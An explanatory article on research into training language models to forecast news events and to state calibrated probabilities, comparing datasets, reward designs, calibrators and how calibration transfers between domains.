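News articles can supply many questions quickly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used them to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions that the article answered, such as who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model checked the questions and discarded most of them.

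| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions from each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Remove questions that the article doesn't clearly resolve, or that aren't about the future | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Remove unsuitable types of answer, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep questions that resolved from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

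The resulting training set, OpenForesight, cost about $2,200, a small fraction of the cost of GPQA, a much smaller science test. The same software can produce a new set when a newer model makes the old one obsolete.

More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer somewhere in their text, such as in the background paragraph. The checking model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the answer's exact words caught the rest. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without leaked answers improved its forecasts, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more.

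Chandak and colleagues preferred questions that ask for a name or a place because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A lucky guess is much less likely when the question asks who will be the next Ukrainian prime minister, so a correct answer is better evidence of good reasoning. The researchers also gave the model up to five extracts from archived news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolved. Because newspapers sometimes report an event late, this gap makes it less likely that an extract reveals the outcome. The extracts raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, depending on the model.

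### Why OpenForecaster's reward has two parts

OpenForecaster gives one answer and a confidence $q$. Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Reward | Formula | Average if the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and $q = p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | $y$ | $p$ |
| Brier-type score only | $y - (q-y)^2$ | $p^2$ |
| Both | $2y - (q-y)^2$ | $p + p^2$ |

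Training the model only for accuracy does not reward it for stating honest confidence. After this training, its Brier-type score was below zero, so it would have scored higher by giving every answer 0% confidence.

The Brier-type score is the same reward as RLCR's. It encourages honesty but gives very little reward for a good guess at a hard question. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01, while "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets 0. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" in about 40% of cases, and a model that guesses less often has fewer chances to learn which guesses succeed. Tan and colleagues did not see this overuse of "Unknown" with the same reward on knowledge questions, possibly because their questions were easier.

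Adding the accuracy term raises the average reward for the same guess from 0.01 to 0.11. The term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't weaken the incentive for honesty. With both terms, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose, and the Brier-type score was as good as with the Brier-type reward alone. Chandak and colleagues kept the plain Brier score for yes-or-no questions, which made up a small part of the final training data.

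### What the training achieved

The final test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not in the training data. OpenForecaster had a better Brier-type score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, but less accurate than several other large models. The same training raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points.

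*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* gives a clearer measure of calibration from an outside test, which compared OpenForecaster with the original Qwen3-8B on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.157 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.164 to 0.084. Discrimination improved only from 63% to 66%, so most of the benefit came from better-calibrated probabilities.

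The evidence about long-range forecasts is weaker. Chandak and colleagues used consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues wrote for events up to 2028. These checks measure how much profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistent forecasts. Chandak and colleagues report in their main text that this profit fell by 44%, but their detailed results show a fall of only 15%. The detailed results also show that contradictions between forecasts for an event and its negation became 46% worse.

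### Other ways to train on outcomes

An earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 110,000 yes-or-no questions, most of them synthetic. The trained model's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of OpenAI's o1, but much less accurate than Polymarket's prices, which had a Brier score of 0.151. The final system averaged seven forecasts per question, so training doesn't account for the whole gain.

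*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved Qwen3-32B by training it on only 5,120 questions, with the logarithmic score as the reward. In Damani and colleagues' lottery, the model learned to give invalid answers under that score, but a model can't avoid the penalty that way when the question is whether a fixed event will happen, yes or no. Limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% also capped the penalty at 6.9. On 293 Metaculus questions, one forecast from the trained model scored much better than the median of seven forecasts from the original (0.179 against 0.239, where lower is better).

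In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, the trained model beat the original on Metaculus and Polymarket questions but did worse on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Its Brier score on the Kalshi questions was 0.258, compared with 0.238 for the original and 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its ECE was also worse, at 0.159 compared with 0.097. All of these were yes-or-no questions about the future, so calibration learned from one source can fail on another even when the type of question is the same.

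*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model to predict events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't leak to the model beforehand. Every evening, software selects 500 yes-or-no questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each question. The following evening, the software collects the outcomes and updates the model using the Brier score.

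Han and colleagues trained three small models in this way for eight days. Accuracy generally rose, and the Brier score and ECE fell. The software discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find an outcome in time, which could bias the training if outcomes that arrive late differ from those that arrive on time. The models could also find prediction-market prices in their searches, so they may partly have learned to look up those prices. A model trained only on events a day away may not be calibrated on events a year away.

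### Several forecasts of the same event

Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet trains a model in Forecast-Dojo's date-restricted news environment by having it forecast each event on several dates. It scores every forecast against the event's eventual outcome, so 1,028 Polymarket events produced 3,965 training tasks. The extra tasks let the model practise with different amounts of evidence, but they don't reduce the noise in the outcomes, since all forecasts of one event share a single result.

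Training on several dates per event improved the forecasts. Ye and colleagues used a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. On Forecast-Dojo, the original GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731. Training on one date per event lowered the score to 0.668, and training on several dates instead lowered it to 0.626. Using several dates rather than one lowered the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

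Ye and colleagues tested whether AlphaBet had improved by finding better articles or by making better use of them. They saved the articles that AlphaBet and the original model had found, then gave both sets to several models. Every model's score was between 0.011 and 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles than with the original model's. When both had the same articles, AlphaBet beat the original model by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities better. AlphaBet was ahead by 0.035 even without any articles, so some of that gain came from being better at assigning probabilities in general.

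Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a model on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. Afifi and colleagues report that this training raised the model's Metaculus score by 7 points when the prompts contained prepared research, but by only 3 points when they didn't.

Afifi and colleagues let the model do its own research during training, as AlphaBet does, but hid market prices from it. Training clearly improved the model's calibration. They report that the trained model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, but a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be luck. Both scores are also worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The questions were hard, because the researchers chose ones with market prices between 10%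 and 90%, but the market scored 0.189 on them.

| System | Training questions | Reward | Brier score, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | About 110,000 | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| OpenForecaster | 52,183 from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier | 0.185 → 0.157 | 0.164 → 0.084 |
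| Future-as-Label | 5,120 | Logarithmic | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| FutureWorld | 500 a day for eight days, before discards | Brier | Improved | Improved |
| Afifi and colleagues' model | 2,113 | Brier | 0.254 after training | 0.185 → 0.128 |
| AlphaBet | 1,028 events on several dates | Brier, all outcomes | 0.731 → 0.626 (scale of 0 to 2) | Not reported |

The final scores can't be used to rank these systems, because each row uses different test questions and a different original model. The gains are also hard to compare, since a badly calibrated model has more room to improve. Ye and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying OpenForecaster's training method to GLM-4.5-Air. The training worsened the model's score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.765, but improved its score on another test, FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583. The model had trained on articles chosen for it, and when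 it had to find its own, it searched and read less than it had before training.

### Learning from a crowd's forecasts

A crowd's forecasts contain more information than a single outcome does. If 200 people forecast an event, their average estimates its probability, and how closely they agree suggests how firmly the evidence supports that estimate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses both the average and the level of agreement in its Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a separate 1-billion-parameter model that corrects another model's forecasts.

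The calibrator reads a question and the other model's forecast, then produces a curve showing how plausible each probability is. In the simplest version, the curve is a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean and variance are

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures the calibrator's uncertainty about it. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the forecast is 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Increasing the parameters to $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$ keeps the forecast at 60% but reduces the standard deviation to about 7 points.

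Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator which curve to choose, because the logarithmic score of one yes-or-no outcome depends only on the mean. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for curves that differ from the spread of human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, they used the forecasts of individual people. Polymarket doesn't publish individual forecasts, so they used the range of prices while the market was open. These aren't quite the same thing, since people can disagree about an event while its price barely moves. (The full calibrator mixes five beta distributions, which lets it represent a crowd split into camps.)

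| Forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, 1,614 questions | Brier score | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.146 | 0.104 | 72.3% |
| Simple correction curve (Platt scaling) | 0.129 | 0.034 | 72.3% |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 | 73.2% |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 74.2% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which the simple curve did almost as well as the calibrator. The crowd's forecasts added a little more, mainly by improving discrimination. The calibrator's advantage was clearer on Kalshi questions, which it had not trained on. There it improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228, while the simple curve worsened it to 0.251.

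The calibrator's variance also predicted forecasting errors better than the models' stated confidence did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula for $v$ contains $m(1-m)$, which is also the expected Brier penalty of an honest forecast. Forecasts near 50% therefore tend to have both a high variance and a large penalty, even if the crowd's disagreement is uninformative. A better test would compare only forecasts with the same mean.

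### Whether calibration carries over

Forecasting training seems to improve calibration on knowledge questions. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, without news articles, on short factual questions (SimpleQA), difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). They report that it was better calibrated on all three than before its forecasting training. They suggest using this calibration to reduce false answers, for example by having software replace any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

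The transfer may be less general than it looks. OpenForecaster learned to give a short answer with a confidence, and that format also suits a quiz. An overconfident model can improve its calibration just by giving lower numbers, without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong. If it then said "I do not know" whenever its confidence was low, it could withhold as many right answers as wrong ones. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would be much stronger evidence that the model had learned something general about its own uncertainty.

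*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Its questions resemble open questions, except that an experiment had already settled each one. A model reads the results of up to 16 related experiments and gives the probability that a biological hypothesis is true. The hypotheses concern how drugs affect gene activity, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and how genetic variants are linked to human traits.

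Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a discrimination of about 75%, but their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%. They partly distinguished more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were too low on average. Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on all three fields fixed this problem. The best version of the trained model, a classifier that outputs a probability directly, reached a Brier score of 0.177 and a discrimination of 82%.

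Igoe and colleagues then trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70.0% of the fully trained model's Brier score performance when tested on drug effects, but only 26.3% on genetic variants. Calibration carried over to the new field, but discrimination did not, because the classifier had not learned enough about that field to rank its hypotheses by likelihood.

Even calibration may have transferred more easily here than it would elsewhere. Exactly half of the hypotheses in every field were true, so a model that had learned to average 50% in two fields would have the right average in the third. With real questions, the share that resolve as "yes" varies more between sources. Most Metaculus questions resolve as "no", for example, and a correction that suits them could be wrong for a source with a different share. This may be why both Future-as-Label and the simple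 correction curve did worse on Kalshi.

Changing the question format can also limit transfer, even among questions about the future. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on questions that ask for a name or place, it did not get better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved its Brier-type score on name-or-place questions, from −0.009 to 0.004, compared with 0.086 after training on name-or-place questions. Training on both formats worked best overall. In FutureWorld, however, models trained only on yes-or-no questions also improved on a test that included multiple-choice and numeric ones.

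### From knowledge questions to forecasts

Developers have far more knowledge questions than resolved events, so they would benefit more from transfer in the opposite direction, where training calibration on knowledge questions improves forecasts of real events. No published study appears to have tested this. Damani and colleagues' other datasets all had recorded answers, and Aggarwal's training on dice and coins taught a model to decline forecasts rather than improve them.

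Calibration training on factual questions will probably improve forecasts only partly. A model can often detect that it doesn't know someone's birthplace because several towns seem equally plausible. To forecast whether a sick singer will cancel a concert, it has to consider how often singers with that illness cancel and how many weeks remain. Practice with birthplaces might teach it to use the middle of the probability scale, but not those base rates.

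An experiment could settle the matter by training four copies of the same model:

- one on knowledge questions
- one on events that resolved after its cutoff
- one on a mixture of the two
- one on knowledge questions with an accuracy reward only, to show the effect of extra training without a calibration reward

The first three copies would use the same reward, and all four would have the same answer format and number of training questions. The researchers would then test them and the untrained model on new knowledge questions and on questions about events whose outcomes became known after all training had finished. Every model would receive the same news articles and no market prices.

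The comparison should also include the untrained model with a simple correction curve fitted to its answers on knowledge questions. If the corrected model forecast as well as the copy trained on knowledge questions, that copy would have learned little more than to lower its stated probabilities. For the same reason, the researchers should report discrimination separately from calibration. They would also need more than 1,300 unrelated events to detect a 5-point error in forecasts of 70%.
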